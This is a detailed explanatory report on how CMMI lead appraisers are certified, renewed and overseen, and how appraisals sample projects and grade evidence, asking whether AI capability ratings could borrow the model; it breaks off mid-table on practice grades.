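# CMMI lead appraisers: how they are certified and overseen, and whether AI capability ratings could have a similar profession

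## What a CMMI rating is and who takes part in giving it

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) is a set of management practices and a five-level scale for how well an organization follows them. It began in the 1980s as a way for the US military to judge software contractors. Companies in many industries now use it, often to show customers that they can run a project. To give a rating, a team conducts an appraisal, in which it examines an organization's records, interviews its staff and decides which level the organization has reached. The team is headed by a lead appraiser, who is trained and certified by the CMMI Institute, the owner of the model. The institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) reports that it approved 24,246 appraisals between 2020 and 2025, including 5,120 in 2025. Most were in China, and most resulted in a level 3 rating.

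Individually certified people who award levels under the control of a central body might also be able to rate AI systems. An AI capability level would describe what a system can do, whereas a CMMI level describes how people in an organization manage their work.

### What the levels describe

A CMMI rating applies to an organizational unit, which may be a whole company or a small part of one. A large company can therefore hold a level 5 rating that covers only one development center. Among appraised units, 72% have 50 or fewer staff, and nearly 90% have fewer than 100.

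The rating covers how the unit works, not the quality of its products. The scheme's founders assumed that good processes lead, in large part, to good software. Appraisal teams now also check the performance improvements a unit reports, such as fewer defects or more punctual delivery, but the CMMI Institute does not let those figures alone decide a level. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), a magazine investigation of the ratings written for chief information officers, quotes Jay Douglass, then director of business development at the body that ran the scheme, as saying, "You can be a Level 5 organization that produces software that might be garbage." Douglass also thought that a higher level significantly reduced a buyer's risk.

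The five levels are easier to understand with an example, here an imaginary unit of sixty people who write payroll software for outside clients. The level names and definitions come from the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*.

At level 1, Initial, the work gets done but often late and over budget. Delivery depends on a few people who know the code, and nobody can confidently tell a client when the next release will arrive. In 2004, Koch placed most of the world's software organizations at this level.

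At level 2, Managed, each project has a plan and a schedule, and its manager tracks the work against them, but projects may do this in quite different ways. At level 3, Defined, the unit addresses these differences with standard processes. Each project adapts them to its circumstances and reports what it learned to the unit.

At level 4, Quantitatively Managed, the unit has enough past data to manage its work statistically. If its code reviews usually find between four and nine defects per thousand lines and one review finds only one, the unit investigates whether the code is unusually good or the reviewers were careless. At level 5, Optimizing, the unit also uses such data to improve the process itself. For example, it traces a recurring error in its tax tables to the way programmers receive tax updates, changes how they receive them, and then checks whether the error occurs less often.

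Each level includes everything below it. Levels 4 and 5 are together called "high maturity". The institute also lists a level 0, Incomplete, for organizations where work may or may not get finished.

The levels are based on a long list of practices. A practice is one thing that the organization should do, and a practice area is a group of practices on one subject, such as Estimating, Peer Reviews or Configuration Management (keeping track of versions). The model has 31 practice areas. The first digit of a practice's number is its level. In the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Model & Viewer Release Notes*, for example, DAR 3.1 is a level 3 practice in the area Decision Analysis and Resolution, with guidance on how an organization makes decisions and who has the authority to make them. Practice areas are grouped into capability areas, and capability areas into categories, as the lead appraiser Jeff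 Dalton explained on his blog, Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2019). The practice area Planning, for example, is in the capability area Planning and Managing Work, which is in the category Managing.

*CMMI Adoption Guidance* (CMMI Institute, 2026) stresses that the model specifies what an organization should do but leaves open how to do it. For example, a unit must estimate its work but may choose its own method. This freedom makes the model usable in very different businesses, but it also means that the appraisal team has to judge whether what a particular unit does satisfies the practice.

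To reach a maturity level, a unit must satisfy a predefined set of practice areas up to that level. CMMI also has "capability levels", from 0 to 3, which grade individual practice areas. They do not measure the capability of AI systems.

### From questionnaire to appraisal

In the 1980s the US Air Force was buying more and more software from contractors and had trouble choosing among them. It asked for help from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department of Defense funds. Watts Humphrey, who had run software development at IBM, joined the SEI in 1986. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, he recalled hearing about a study of 17 major software procurements. All 17 were late, by about 75% on average, so a four-year contract would take seven years. When Humphrey asked how the Air Force had picked the 17,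 he learned that they were all of its large systems. He told the Air Force that every contractor was failing, so it did not have a selection problem.

Humphrey proposed instead to identify what distinguished competent software work and to ask contractors about it. Hardly anyone had evidence about this, and by his own account he relied mainly on what he had seen work at IBM.

The result was a list of yes-or-no questions, which Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, published with a scoring rule and the first version of the five levels. To qualify for level 2, a contractor had to answer yes to at least 80% of the level 2 questions, and to at least 90% of those marked with an asterisk. For level 3, the assessors pooled the level 2 and level 3 questions and applied the same two thresholds to the pool, and they went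 on in this way up to level 5. They then averaged the levels of the projects they had looked at. Humphrey and colleagues noted that they had set the thresholds arbitrarily, for the sake of consistency. (Their level names differ a little from today's: "Managed" was then level 4, and level 2 was "Repeatable".)

Contractors learned to beat the questionnaire. "It was easy to cram for the test," Jesse Martak, who had headed a development group in Westinghouse's defense business, told Koch. Bidders received the questions in advance with the request for proposals. Humphrey and colleagues had intended this, because they wanted the process to be public so that contractors could prepare for it and improve as they did so. A trained team was also supposed to visit each bidder, normally for at least three days, and ask for material to back up the yes answers that decided the level. If Martak's account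 is reliable, those visits were a weak check.

In 1991 the SEI replaced the questionnaire with a detailed model of good practice, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software, and added lead appraisers, whom it trained and authorized. A lead appraiser went into the company with a team, looked for proof that a sample of projects followed the model, and interviewed managers and developers in confidence, usually over one to three weeks. Martak, who later became a lead appraiser himself, told his management that the new appraisals were different: "If you have a good lead appraiser, you can't fake it out." The scheme has depended on having good lead appraisers ever since.

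The makeup of the appraisal team had also changed. Humphrey and colleagues had written the 1987 method for the buyer, who would send a single team to visit all the competing bidders. In the appraisals Koch described in 2004, the lead appraiser's team came from inside the company being appraised.

Other disciplines wanted their own models, and the overlap became a nuisance. According to Paulk's history of the CMM, work on a second version of the software model stopped in 1997 in favor of CMMI, which merged software engineering, systems engineering and integrated product development. Under the older appraisal method, the team had to find the evidence that a company met each goal, which would have taken too long with the merged model's many more practices. Some people also doubted that two teams would reach the same conclusion about the same company. InformIT's *New Aspects of the CMMI SCAMPI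 Method* describes the method developed in response, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), in which the organization gathers the evidence and links it to each practice, and the team verifies it. This saved labor, but it let the organization assemble the case for its own rating.

By January 2013 Carnegie Mellon had moved the whole scheme from the SEI to a new body, the CMMI Institute. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, bought the institute in March 2016.

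Version 2.0 of the model followed in March 2018. The CMMI Institute's *Goodbye CMMI V1.3, Time to Fade into the Sunset!* attributes the change to problems with appraisals under version 1.3. According to the institute, these appraisals took staff away from their work for up to two weeks, and the disruption set off a "race to the bottom" in which misinformed, inexperienced or unethical lead appraisers offered shortened "cookie cutter" appraisals. Organizations chased levels, and appraisals turned into box-checking. The institute was promoting a new product when it wrote this, so it had a reason to criticize the old one. But it was also criticizing appraisers who worked under its own authority, which makes the account harder to dismiss.

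Version 3.0, released in April 2023, expanded the model to eight domains. ISACA's *CMMI Updates Take Performance Improvements to the Next Level* (2023) lists security, safety, data management, people management and virtual work alongside the older domains of development, services and suppliers. Development still accounts for 88% of appraisals. Version 4.0, the Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM) model, followed in July 2026 with AI guidance in all 31 practice areas. According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, it has its own appraisal and its own lead appraiser certification. It rates how well an organization governs and uses AI, not the AI systems themselves.

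### Old and new names for appraisals

Older documents use the terms SCAMPI Class A, B and C, while newer ones refer to benchmark and evaluation appraisals. Under the Software Engineering Institute, the three classes differed in how much evidence the team needed and who could lead it. The institute's *Appraisal Requirements for CMMI, Version 1.2* (2006) required both documents and interviews for Classes A and B, but only one of the two for Class C. Only Class A required a lead appraiser, and only Class A could produce a rating.

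Version 2.0 did away with the classes. The CMMI Institute's *Types of CMMI Appraisals* describes the four types that exist now.

| Current type | SCAMPI class it replaced | Smallest team, including the leader | Rating | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A | 4 | Yes | 3 years |
| Sustainment | None | 2 | Yes, keeps an existing rating alive | 2 years |
| Action plan reappraisal | None | Same as the appraisal before it | Yes, if the unit fixes its gaps | Same as the appraisal before it |
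| Evaluation | B and C | 1 | No | Does not apply |

A first rating requires a benchmark appraisal. A sustainment appraisal is a lighter check, open only to units that have changed little since their last benchmark. In Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *We need CMMI Level 3. What are the different types of appraisals* (2025), Dalton lists rapid growth, new management and reorganization as grounds for refusing one. After three sustainment appraisals in a row, the unit must have another full benchmark appraisal. A unit that narrowly missed its target can have an action plan reappraisal. Dalton says this is allowed only if under 5% of practices need repair and the unit can repair them within 120 days.

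Evaluation appraisals are the loosest type. Dalton describes one as "whatever you want it to be." Many companies were used to doing C, B and A appraisals in order, with C as a gap analysis, B as a rehearsal and A as the final examination. The single new category confused them, so Dalton's firm still sells an "Evaluation B" and an "Evaluation C".

### Who takes part, and what each wants

Only the CMMI Institute may affirm a rating. Under the rules in its *CMMI Stewardship*, an organization may not announce a result or use it in a bid until the institute has accepted it. The institute also sells subscriptions to the text of the model, with the AI material in a separate, extended subscription, according to its *CMMI Model Access Updates 2026* (2026). It therefore gains when more organizations use CMMI and loses if buyers stop believing the ratings, and these two interests can conflict.

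The institute has licensed more than 300 firms, called partners, to deliver appraisals. A lead appraiser must be sponsored by a partner, which may be a large consultancy or a very small one. Partners want clients who will return when their ratings expire.

The lead appraiser must make sure that the appraisal follows the official method, that the team members are competent, and that the client receives the results. Lead appraisers want paid work and a good reputation among clients. They also want to keep their certification, which takes training and experience to earn and which the institute can withdraw.

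The other team members have the most awkward position because they are often employees of the organization under appraisal and must look for faults in their colleagues' work. One lead appraiser told Koch that such people "have conflicting objectives" because they need to be objective while their employer wants a certain level. The staff they interview can feel the same pressure. David Constant, another lead appraiser, found that management at one company had coached every developer on what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming the people he wanted to see just before each session. He thought the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching.

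The appraisal sponsor, normally a senior manager of the organization, commissions and pays for the appraisal, makes staff available and approves the plan before the team collects any data. The SEI's requirements also made the sponsor, who was the customer, responsible for verifying that the team leader was qualified. Some sponsors want to learn where their organization is weak, while others need a rating by a certain date because a contract depends on it. In about 1994, a lead appraiser whom Koch calls Jane Smith met an executive whose company wanted to bid for defense work. "How much for a Level 2?" he asked. Smith walked out, but a colleague who had come with her stayed, and the company got its rating.

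The last party is the buyer, the government agency or company that relies on the rating when it chooses a supplier. Buyers want a quick way to shorten a list of firms they do not know. By 2004 many US agencies insisted on level 3, and the chief information officer of Guardian Life Insurance described level 5 as "a condition of getting into the game" for offshore suppliers. Yet the buyer usually has no part in the appraisal, and few buyers asked what the rating was based on. The head of one Indian software company with a level 5 rating told Koch that fewer than 10% of customers wanted proof of it. Rick Harris, who ran application development at OnStar, a division of General Motors, found that even at one of his level 5 suppliers, a manager did not know how to write a software test plan. Harris's own staff had to teach the manager.

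## How a person becomes a lead appraiser

Few buyers ask what a rating was based on, so in practice they trust the lead appraiser who headed the team. One reader of Jeff Dalton's blog, Ask the CMMI Appraiser, had taken a couple of classes, and their company already wanted to sell appraisals with them in charge. Dalton's reply, *my company wants me to be their lead* (2012), listed the remaining requirements, including a "grueling" observed appraisal lasting 5 to 10 days. The route has changed since then, but it still ends with an observed appraisal.

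### Getting admitted

A candidate needs a partner firm as sponsor before applying, and the partner pays for the observed appraisal, so nobody can enter the profession independently. Even after certification, a lead appraiser whose partner withdraws its sponsorship may not lead appraisals until the certification is active again.

The CMMI Institute's *Certified CMMI Lead Appraiser* lists the experience a candidate needs. The candidate chooses a domain, development or services, and must have worked in it for at least eight years, with at least three years spent interpreting or applying CMMI in that kind of work. The candidate must also have served in or coached a group that improves an organization's processes, and have a year's experience presenting information to others.

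Candidates must also have taken part in two appraisals in the 24 months before their training. Benchmark, sustainment and evaluation appraisals all count, but evaluation appraisals give no rating, so a candidate could reach the training course without ever having been on a team that awarded a level. The older route prevented this by requiring either two Class A appraisals, the kind that gave ratings, or one Class A and two of the lesser classes, according to the CMMI Institute's *Certified SCAMPI Lead Appraiser Certifications*. That route also required ten years in the domain and a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

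A committee at the institute reviews each application, which includes a résumé, a cover letter and a written scenario. Candidates must be fluent in English, although most appraisals take place in China. The institute publishes many of its policies in Chinese, but the main qualifying exam is available only in English.

### Courses and exams

The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guide for CMMI Credentials* (2025) gives the order of the courses and exams. The table also includes the institute's listed fees.

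| Step | Length | Listed fee | What the candidate must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building Organizational Capability | 4 days | Varies by course | Attend in full |
| Practitioner exam | 4 hours | Not listed here | Pass 120 questions, without a proctor |
| High Maturity Concepts | 1 day | Varies by course | Attend in full |
| Applying CMMI | 5 days | $5,000 | Score 75% overall |
| Professional exam | 4 hours | Included with Applying CMMI | Pass 120 questions, with a proctor |
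| Lead Appraiser Training | 6 days | $10,000 | Score 75% overall |
| Observed appraisal | At least 5 days of conduct | Billed to the partner | Satisfy the observer and the institute |

The Professional exam is the main test of whether a candidate understands the model. The exam policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification* (2025) series allows candidates to look up the model on screen but to use no other material. One sample question in the institute's guide asks which practice area would best help a manufacturer recover from a hurricane, and the answer is Continuity. Another asks which of four possible aims is not a proper objective for quality and performance, and the answer is reaching a particular maturity level.

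Every exam question is multiple choice, with one correct answer. This format can test whether someone knows the model, but an appraiser also has to decide whether an untidy set of real documents satisfies a practice. In 2024 ISACA, the institute's parent body, wrote new exam questions and set new pass marks for version 3.0 of the model.

After studying the model, candidates learn the appraisal method in Lead Appraiser Training. The CMMI Institute's *Lead Appraiser Training* page lists two sessions for 2026, in May and October. Eight weeks before a session, students receive an assignment to study the Method Definition Document, the rulebook for appraisals, and draft an appraisal plan. The institute removes anyone whose work is unsatisfactory. The remaining students use their plans in class exercises.

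Instructors assess students on the advance assignment, class participation, a final assignment and a final test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions based on the rulebook, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Lead Appraiser Training Assessment*. A student who passes the course becomes a candidate lead appraiser and can prepare for the observation.

### The observed appraisal

The candidate leads an appraisal for a real client while an experienced observer watches. The candidate has to find the client, and the CMMI Institute's *Certification Candidates* suggests asking existing customers. The request for an observation must reach the institute at least 90 days before the appraisal and include three possible dates. The institute then appoints the observer, and candidates may not ask for a particular person. The institute also checks that the observer has no conflict of interest with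 the candidate, the partner or the organization.

The observation policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification* (2025) series sets minimum conditions so that candidates cannot qualify on a very easy appraisal. The appraisal must be a benchmark appraisal of a single organizational unit. It must aim for maturity level 3 in at least one domain and cover all applicable level 2 and level 3 practices in the practice areas under review. The team must spend at least five days on the conduct phase, in which it examines evidence and interviews staff. The observer must receive a draft of the plan at least 30 days before that phase begins.

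For a development appraisal, the unit must supply at least two projects and one support function, such as a quality or training group. Together they must provide evidence for every practice in scope. A services appraisal needs only one project and one support function, but if there is only one project, it must include at least two services. The team must interview at least 12 people if the unit has more than 50 full-time staff, and at least seven if it has fewer. Since most appraised units are small, a candidate can often qualify by interviewing seven people.

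The candidate must not belong to the appraised unit or have helped to create or use its processes. A candidate from another part of the same organization needs the institute's approval. The appraisal sponsor should not be one of the candidate's superiors, and the plan must record every conflict of interest.

The observer is not a member of the appraisal team but may ask to see the unit's documents to check how the candidate has interpreted a practice area. If the organization refuses, the observation cannot go ahead. This is the closest the route comes to having a second expert check a candidate's judgment against the evidence. According to the institute's guide to its credentials, the observer must also coach the candidate throughout. Coaching probably makes the appraisal better for the client, but it makes the observation a weaker test because the observer may correct a mistake that the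 candidate would have made alone.

As worded, the policy requires only that the appraisal target level 3, so a candidate could pass by correctly finding that the unit falls short. That would be awkward, since the unit may be a customer of the candidate's firm. A unit that narrowly missed level 3 also could not use an action plan reappraisal to reach it, because the policy rules that out for observed appraisals.

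After the appraisal, the candidate has 30 days to submit the results. The team members and the sponsor send feedback forms, and the observer decides whether to recommend certification. The institute must accept the appraisal, and its quality management staff must approve the observer's report. Some candidates may complete extra work to correct weaknesses, and the institute must approve that work too. The three-year certification begins only after all these steps are complete and the partner has paid.

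The institute lists a rate of $275 an hour for the observer. It estimates 82 hours for an observation in the observer's own country, or $22,550, and 90 hours for an international one, or $24,750. These sums are only a guide because, according to the same page, the institute has charged flat rates since 2021, plus travel for observations in person. If the flat rate is similar, the two priced courses and the observation cost about $37,500 together, before travel and the introductory courses. A partner that spends this much will want the new lead appraiser to bring in work.

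### Extra credentials for levels 4 and 5, and for AI

An ordinary lead appraiser is not allowed to lead an appraisal for level 4 or 5. At those levels the appraiser has to judge whether an organization uses statistics properly and whether it applies them to anything important. For example, the payroll unit described earlier could keep excellent statistical control over how long its staff take to fill in timesheets without benefiting any client.

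The Software Engineering Institute had this problem in mind when it introduced the credential. In *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, Hayes (2007) presented the certification as a way to base all appraisal results on common criteria and to make sure organizations got the intended benefits. The rulebook already required lead appraisers to check that statistical work served business goals, to prevent "the granting of high maturity ratings for trivial improvements." But reports were arriving that did not mention business goals or say which processes the organization managed statistically. Hayes noted that some lead appraisers did not seem to know the reporting rules. Lead appraisers the institute had already authorized were therefore not all applying the top levels in the same way.

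The CMMI Institute's *Certified High Maturity Lead Appraiser Certification* now requires a candidate to have led at least five appraisals that gave ratings. Two must be benchmark appraisals, but the rest may be older SCAMPI Class A appraisals. ISACA's *Pathway to CMMI AI Maturity Practice Excellence* (2026) adds that the five must fall within the last five years. The requirement was two appraisals in the CMMI Institute's *Certified High Maturity Lead Appraiser Certifications*, from the SCAMPI period, and ten in another version of the institute's page, apparently published between the other two.

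Candidates must also have served on the teams of two high maturity appraisals, and have two years' recent experience of high maturity work. They take a four-day course, Achieving High Maturity, and then two exams:

- The written exam costs $500 and has 120 multiple-choice questions. Candidates have four hours and may not consult the model, according to the CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Lead Appraiser Entrance Exam*.
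- The oral exam costs $2,500 and usually lasts between two and two and a half hours. Two examiners question the candidate about statistics, the model and the candidate's own experience, as the CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Lead Appraiser Oral Exam* describes.

The oral exam is the step best suited to testing judgment, because examiners can ask a candidate to explain an interpretation and then challenge it. But the institute does not list an observed high maturity appraisal among the steps, so a person can lead a level 5 appraisal after being observed only at level 3.

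The 2026 credential for the AI Maturity model adds much less. An existing lead appraiser needs six months' experience of AI adoption, a one-day course and an exam, for $1,750, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Lead Appraiser Training*. The required knowledge includes basic terms, the main kinds of machine learning, and how organizations obtain, retrain and monitor models. This may be enough to examine how an organization manages AI, but it does not include how to measure what an AI system can do.

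### Staying certified

Lead appraisers renew their certification every three years by collecting 120 credits. The Chinese text of the CMMI Institute's renewal policy, *CMMI 认证* (2025), requires at least 70 of these to come from leading appraisals, at ten credits for each full day of the conduct phase. At least 50 must come from education and work for the CMMI community, such as attending conferences, serving on other teams or joining a working group. Appraisers also need at least eight credits in each domain they want to keep.

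Seventy credits amount to seven days of leading appraisals in three years, so one five-day appraisal and one two-day appraisal would be enough. Evaluation appraisals count if the appraiser submits them and the institute approves them, so a lead appraiser can renew without leading any appraisal that gives a rating. The education credits are also fairly easy to earn. A two-hour talk on CMMI earns ten credits the first time a lead appraiser gives it, as much as a full day of leading an appraisal.

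An appraiser who falls short of the renewal requirements can ask for one extension of up to six months. Renewal does not require a new observation or a retake of the Professional exam, though people who hold only the Professional certification must pass that exam again every three years. The institute seems to assume that regular practice keeps an appraiser's judgment sound, but it requires little practice and does not retest that judgment.

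### How many lead appraisers there are

In 2004, about 220 people were authorized to lead appraisals under the older model. There appears to be no published current total, but the institute's directory lets clients look up individual lead appraisers.

The CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Delivery Limits Policy* limits a lead appraiser to four benchmark or sustainment appraisals in any 60 days, because planning, conducting and reporting several at once threatens their quality. The institute may allow a fifth, but not if any of the appraisals is for high maturity or covers several domains or units.

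A limit of four appraisals every 60 days allows about 24 a year. If all 5,120 appraisals from 2025 were subject to the limit, and nobody had permission to exceed it, at least 213 lead appraisers would have been needed. The true number is probably much higher, since few people could work at the limit all year. At 82 hours per appraisal, the time the institute allows for an observer, 24 appraisals would take 1,968 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The average would be about ten appraisals each with 500 active lead appraisers and about five with 1,000.

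The average would also hide large differences in experience. Of two lead appraisers with the same certificate, one may have led seven days of appraisals in three years and the other dozens of appraisals.

### What the route tests

Becoming a lead appraiser takes a lot of experience, time and money. The process ensures that a new lead appraiser has worked in the field for years, knows the model and the rulebook, and has led at least one full appraisal while an expert observed. This is good reason to expect a competent appraisal, but weaker reason to expect that two lead appraisers would give the same unit the same level.

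The observation cannot show whether one candidate rates more strictly than another, because each candidate appraises a different unit and the observer does not produce a separate rating. A strict candidate and a lenient one may both follow the method correctly and pass. The observers may also differ in what they accept.

The institute could test whether candidates agree with experienced lead appraisers by giving every candidate the same documents and interview notes and asking each to judge the practices alone. Students may well discuss shared cases in class, but the institute lists no minimum level of agreement among its requirements for certification or renewal.

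## How an appraisal samples work, judges evidence and arrives at a level

Certification does not test whether two lead appraisers would give the same unit the same level, so the consistency of ratings depends heavily on the appraisal method. The CMMI Institute describes its method as capable of accurate and consistent results. The method has strict rules on some matters, such as how long before an appraisal the team must settle its list of projects, but it lets the team decide others, including whether a weakness is serious enough to keep a unit from getting the level.

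The older rules are easier to study than the current ones because the SEI released its 2001 rulebook for unlimited public distribution. A year's access to the current Method Definition Document costs $350, according to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Method Definition Document* page. Lead appraisers may briefly show it on screen during an appraisal, but ISACA (2024) does not let them hand over any part of it, so a client who wants to check that the lead appraiser is following the rules has to buy access too.

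The CMMI Institute publishes its policies and short guidance notes called quality tips. According to its *CMMI Partners* page, it released most of the current tips in July 2025, a year before version 4.0 of the model.

### The three phases

The current method divides an appraisal into planning, conduct and reporting, as SCAMPI version 1.3 did. This division dates back at least to the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001), which split the three phases into eleven processes.

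An excerpt from the CMMI Institute's version 1.3 rulebook describes each phase of an appraisal. During planning, the lead appraiser and the sponsor agree on the appraisal's purpose and on which organizational unit and practice areas to examine. The unit's staff collect documents that show how they carry out each practice. If too much is missing, the lead appraiser can delay or cancel the appraisal.

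In the conduct phase, the team reads the documents, interviews staff and takes notes. It compares these notes with the model and records any gaps as findings. Staff of the unit can normally respond before the findings become final. Version 1.3 allowed up to 90 days for this phase. An employee could expect to spend one to three hours in interviews, while the employee who coordinated the appraisal might spend weeks on it.

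In the reporting phase, the team presents its results to the sponsor, and the lead appraiser sends a package of data to the institute.

### How version 1.3 chose projects

A team cannot examine everything a large unit does, so it samples projects. *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* (Campo, 2012), a conference tutorial by an engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon, explained how version 1.3 did this.

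The lead appraiser and the sponsor began by listing "sampling factors", the differences that change how projects work. They had to consider location, customer, size, organizational structure and type of work, and could add others. Projects that shared the same factors formed a subgroup. A formula then gave the smallest number of projects that the team could examine from each subgroup:

Minimum sample = (number of subgroups × projects in this subgroup) ÷ all projects in the unit

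Any result below one became one, and larger results followed the normal rounding rules. Campo applied the formula to Bindy, an imaginary company with 149 projects in two cities.

| Subgroup | Projects | Result of formula | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, new software, defense | 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Boston, maintenance, commercial | 49 | 1.64 | 2 |
| Indianapolis, new software, commercial | 5 | 0.17 | 1 |
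| Indianapolis, new software, defense | 16 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Indianapolis, maintenance, defense | 75 | 2.52 | 3 |
| Total | 149 | 5.00 | 8 |

Before rounding, the results always added up to the number of subgroups, so the sample size depended on how many subgroups a unit had and hardly at all on how many projects it had. A unit with one subgroup needed to supply only one project, whether it had ten or a thousand. This gave any unit that wanted an easy appraisal a reason to report few differences among its projects. In the published results that Campo reviewed, 78% of appraisals had three or fewer subgroups, and 70% examined four or fewer projects. Many of these units probably did have uniform work, since most appraised units are small.

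Even so, version 1.3 was more precise than the rules before it. Version 1.1 required only that evidence "typically" come from at least two projects. The Business Transformation Institute complained that the rulebook had little advice on building a representative sample. Version 1.2 required units with more than three projects to show each project-level practice at least three times, and the number of appraisals that examined exactly three projects rose sharply.

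Version 1.3 also had "coverage rules" on how much evidence each sampled project had to supply. In Bindy's largest subgroup, the team had to sample three of the 75 projects. One had to supply both documents and statements from staff for every practice area that projects in the subgroup carried out. Another had to supply both kinds of evidence for at least one practice area, and the third could supply just one kind for one practice area. The team might therefore examine only one of the 75 projects thoroughly. The team had to include every support function, such as a quality or training group, and each had to supply both kinds of evidence for all its work.

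The formula set the number of projects to sample, but people chose which ones. Campo advised units to consider how far along each project was, whether it had customer reviews coming up and whether its work was classified. These criteria are sensible, but a unit could also use them to keep a badly run project out of the sample.

A company could also exclude projects from the organizational unit before anyone applied the formula. In an example from the CMMI Institute's *Excluded Projects*, a company has 13 development projects but defines the unit as the six it runs for the army. Those six form two subgroups, and the formula requires one project from each. The team can therefore rate all six after examining two. This is legitimate as long as the rating names the army work, but a buyer who sees only the company's name could easily assume the rating also covers the other seven.

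### The computer-drawn sample

Since 2019, a computer at the institute has chosen the projects. As Jeff Dalton explained on Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2021), the lead appraiser sends in a list of all the unit's projects. The computer selects some of them, then selects practice areas for each. One project team might have to show how it estimates and plans, for example, and another how it tests.

The unit's own description of its projects still affects the draw. Under the CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020), the lead appraiser first marks each project as eligible, ineligible or "not yet" for each practice area. "Not yet" means that the project will carry out the practices later but has not started any of them. If it has started even one, the lead appraiser must mark the project eligible. "Ineligible" means that the project will never have enough evidence. Marking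 projects ineligible can put the target level at risk, which discourages units from overusing the category. Sampling factors also still affect the draw. Since January 2024, an appraisal that covers several domains, such as development and services, has had to use the domain as a sampling factor even if all projects work in the same way, according to the CMMI Institute's *Domain Sampling Factor*.

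Under the random sample policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025) series, the lead appraiser must request the sample between 35 and 60 days before the conduct phase. They may reject the first two samples but must use the third. The CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023) adds that the lead appraiser must accept a sample at least 30 days before the conduct phase. The unit therefore has about a month to prepare the selected projects.

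The sponsor may ask to include a particular project in the sample. The lead appraiser may also add projects from the original list, but neither can remove any. Adding a well-run project does not hide a badly run one, though it may make the badly run one look like an exception.

A sustainment appraisal is a lighter check that extends a rating. The institute bases the sample on the projects the team appraised in the preceding benchmark, so a project left out of the benchmark may also be left out of the later check.

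### What two rejections are worth

Suppose the payroll software unit described earlier has ten projects, two of them badly run, and the computer draws three. There are 120 possible samples, and 56 contain neither bad project. If the unit had to accept the first sample, it would have about a 47% chance of avoiding both bad projects.

Suppose that someone who knows which projects are bad rejects any sample that contains one. The unit ends up with a bad project in its sample only if all three draws contain one, which has a probability of (8/15)³, or about 15%. It therefore gets a clean sample about 85% of the time. Under version 1.3, a unit that picked its own three projects could have avoided both bad ones every time. The random draw improves on this, but the right to reject two samples removes most of the improvement.

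This calculation assumes that each project is equally likely to be selected and that the draws are independent. It also ignores subgroups and assumes that the team examines all of each selected project. The computer actually selects only some practice areas for a project, which makes weaknesses easier to miss. If each selected project were examined on half the practice areas, a project that was weak in one area would have only a 15% chance of being examined on it. In a unit with just three or four projects, nearly all of them may be selected, so rejecting samples would achieve little.

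The calculation also assumes that the lead appraiser may reject a sample for any reason. The policy lists no acceptable grounds for rejection and mentions no requirement to give a reason. It refers lead appraisers to activity 1.1.4 of the licensed rulebook for further requirements, which may restrict rejections. Some reasons for rejecting a sample would be innocent, such as all of a project's staff being at a customer's site that week.

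Even the third sample may not be final. A lead appraiser who finds it unacceptable can create a new appraisal record and start again, as long as the new sample meets the same deadlines. With six draws instead of three, the unit in the example would get a clean sample about 98% of the time. Starting again delays the appraisal by some weeks, which may be too long for a unit with a contract deadline. The institute could make this strategy much harder by requiring a written reason for each rejection and publishing how many samples each appraisal used.

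### What counts as evidence

CMMI appraisals use two kinds of objective evidence, artifacts and affirmations. Under version 1.3, Campo defined an artifact as something tangible that shows people did the work. It can be the main output of a practice, such as the estimate from an estimating practice, or a consequence of the practice, such as the minutes of a meeting about the estimate.

Through version 1.2, the rules called the outputs of a practice direct artifacts and its consequences indirect artifacts. For each practice, a project had to supply a direct artifact and support it with either an indirect artifact or an affirmation. Teams argued over which documents were direct. Version 1.3 dropped the distinction, which Campo welcomed as an end to "direct vs. indirect evidence quarreling."

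An affirmation is a statement in which people who do the work say whether they follow the practice. They can make it in an interview, a demonstration or an email, but the appraisal team must control the exchange. A manager's prepared speech would not qualify, because the team needs to ask questions the staff have not rehearsed.

Version 1.3 also required artifacts to have been created or revised before the conduct phase began. The team could look at a later document but could not accept it as the only evidence of a practice, so a unit could not fill a gap by writing a missing plan between interviews. The rule did not exclude a plan written the week before the conduct phase, so the team still had to notice if a project had run for a year without one.

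The current rules on evidence are partly public. According to the CMMI Institute's *Appraising the Supporting Implementation Capability Area* (2020), evidence must come from work by the sampled projects and support functions, and from people with a defined role in the process. Artifacts and affirmations must agree, and both must concern work finished before the appraisal, so a promise to follow a practice in future does not count.

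Evidence must also come from the unit itself. The CMMI Institute's tip *Data Sufficiency* tells lead appraisers to trace every document and statement to the unit's own projects and support functions, and to investigate anything that does not fit the sponsor's description of the unit. This is difficult for a lead appraiser who cannot read the unit's language and must depend on an interpreter, so the tip treats the interpreter's skill and objectivity as vital to confirming that documents are authentic.

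Since the unit still collects most of the evidence itself, the team may never see documents that would count against it.

### Grading one practice

The team gives each practice a grade, which the rulebook calls a characterization. An appraisal of a California court project, described below, listed all the grades and their requirements under version 1.2. Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025) gives the grades' current names.

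| Grade in SCAMPI | Current name | Evidence required under version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Implemented | Fully Met | An adequate direct artifact, other evidence to confirm it, and no weaknesses |
| Largely Implemented | Largely Met | The same evidence, but with one or more weaknesses |
| Partially Implemented | Partially Met | Weaknesses, and either no adequate direct artifact or nothing to confirm it |
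| Not Implemented | Does not meet | No adequate direct artifact and no other evidence |
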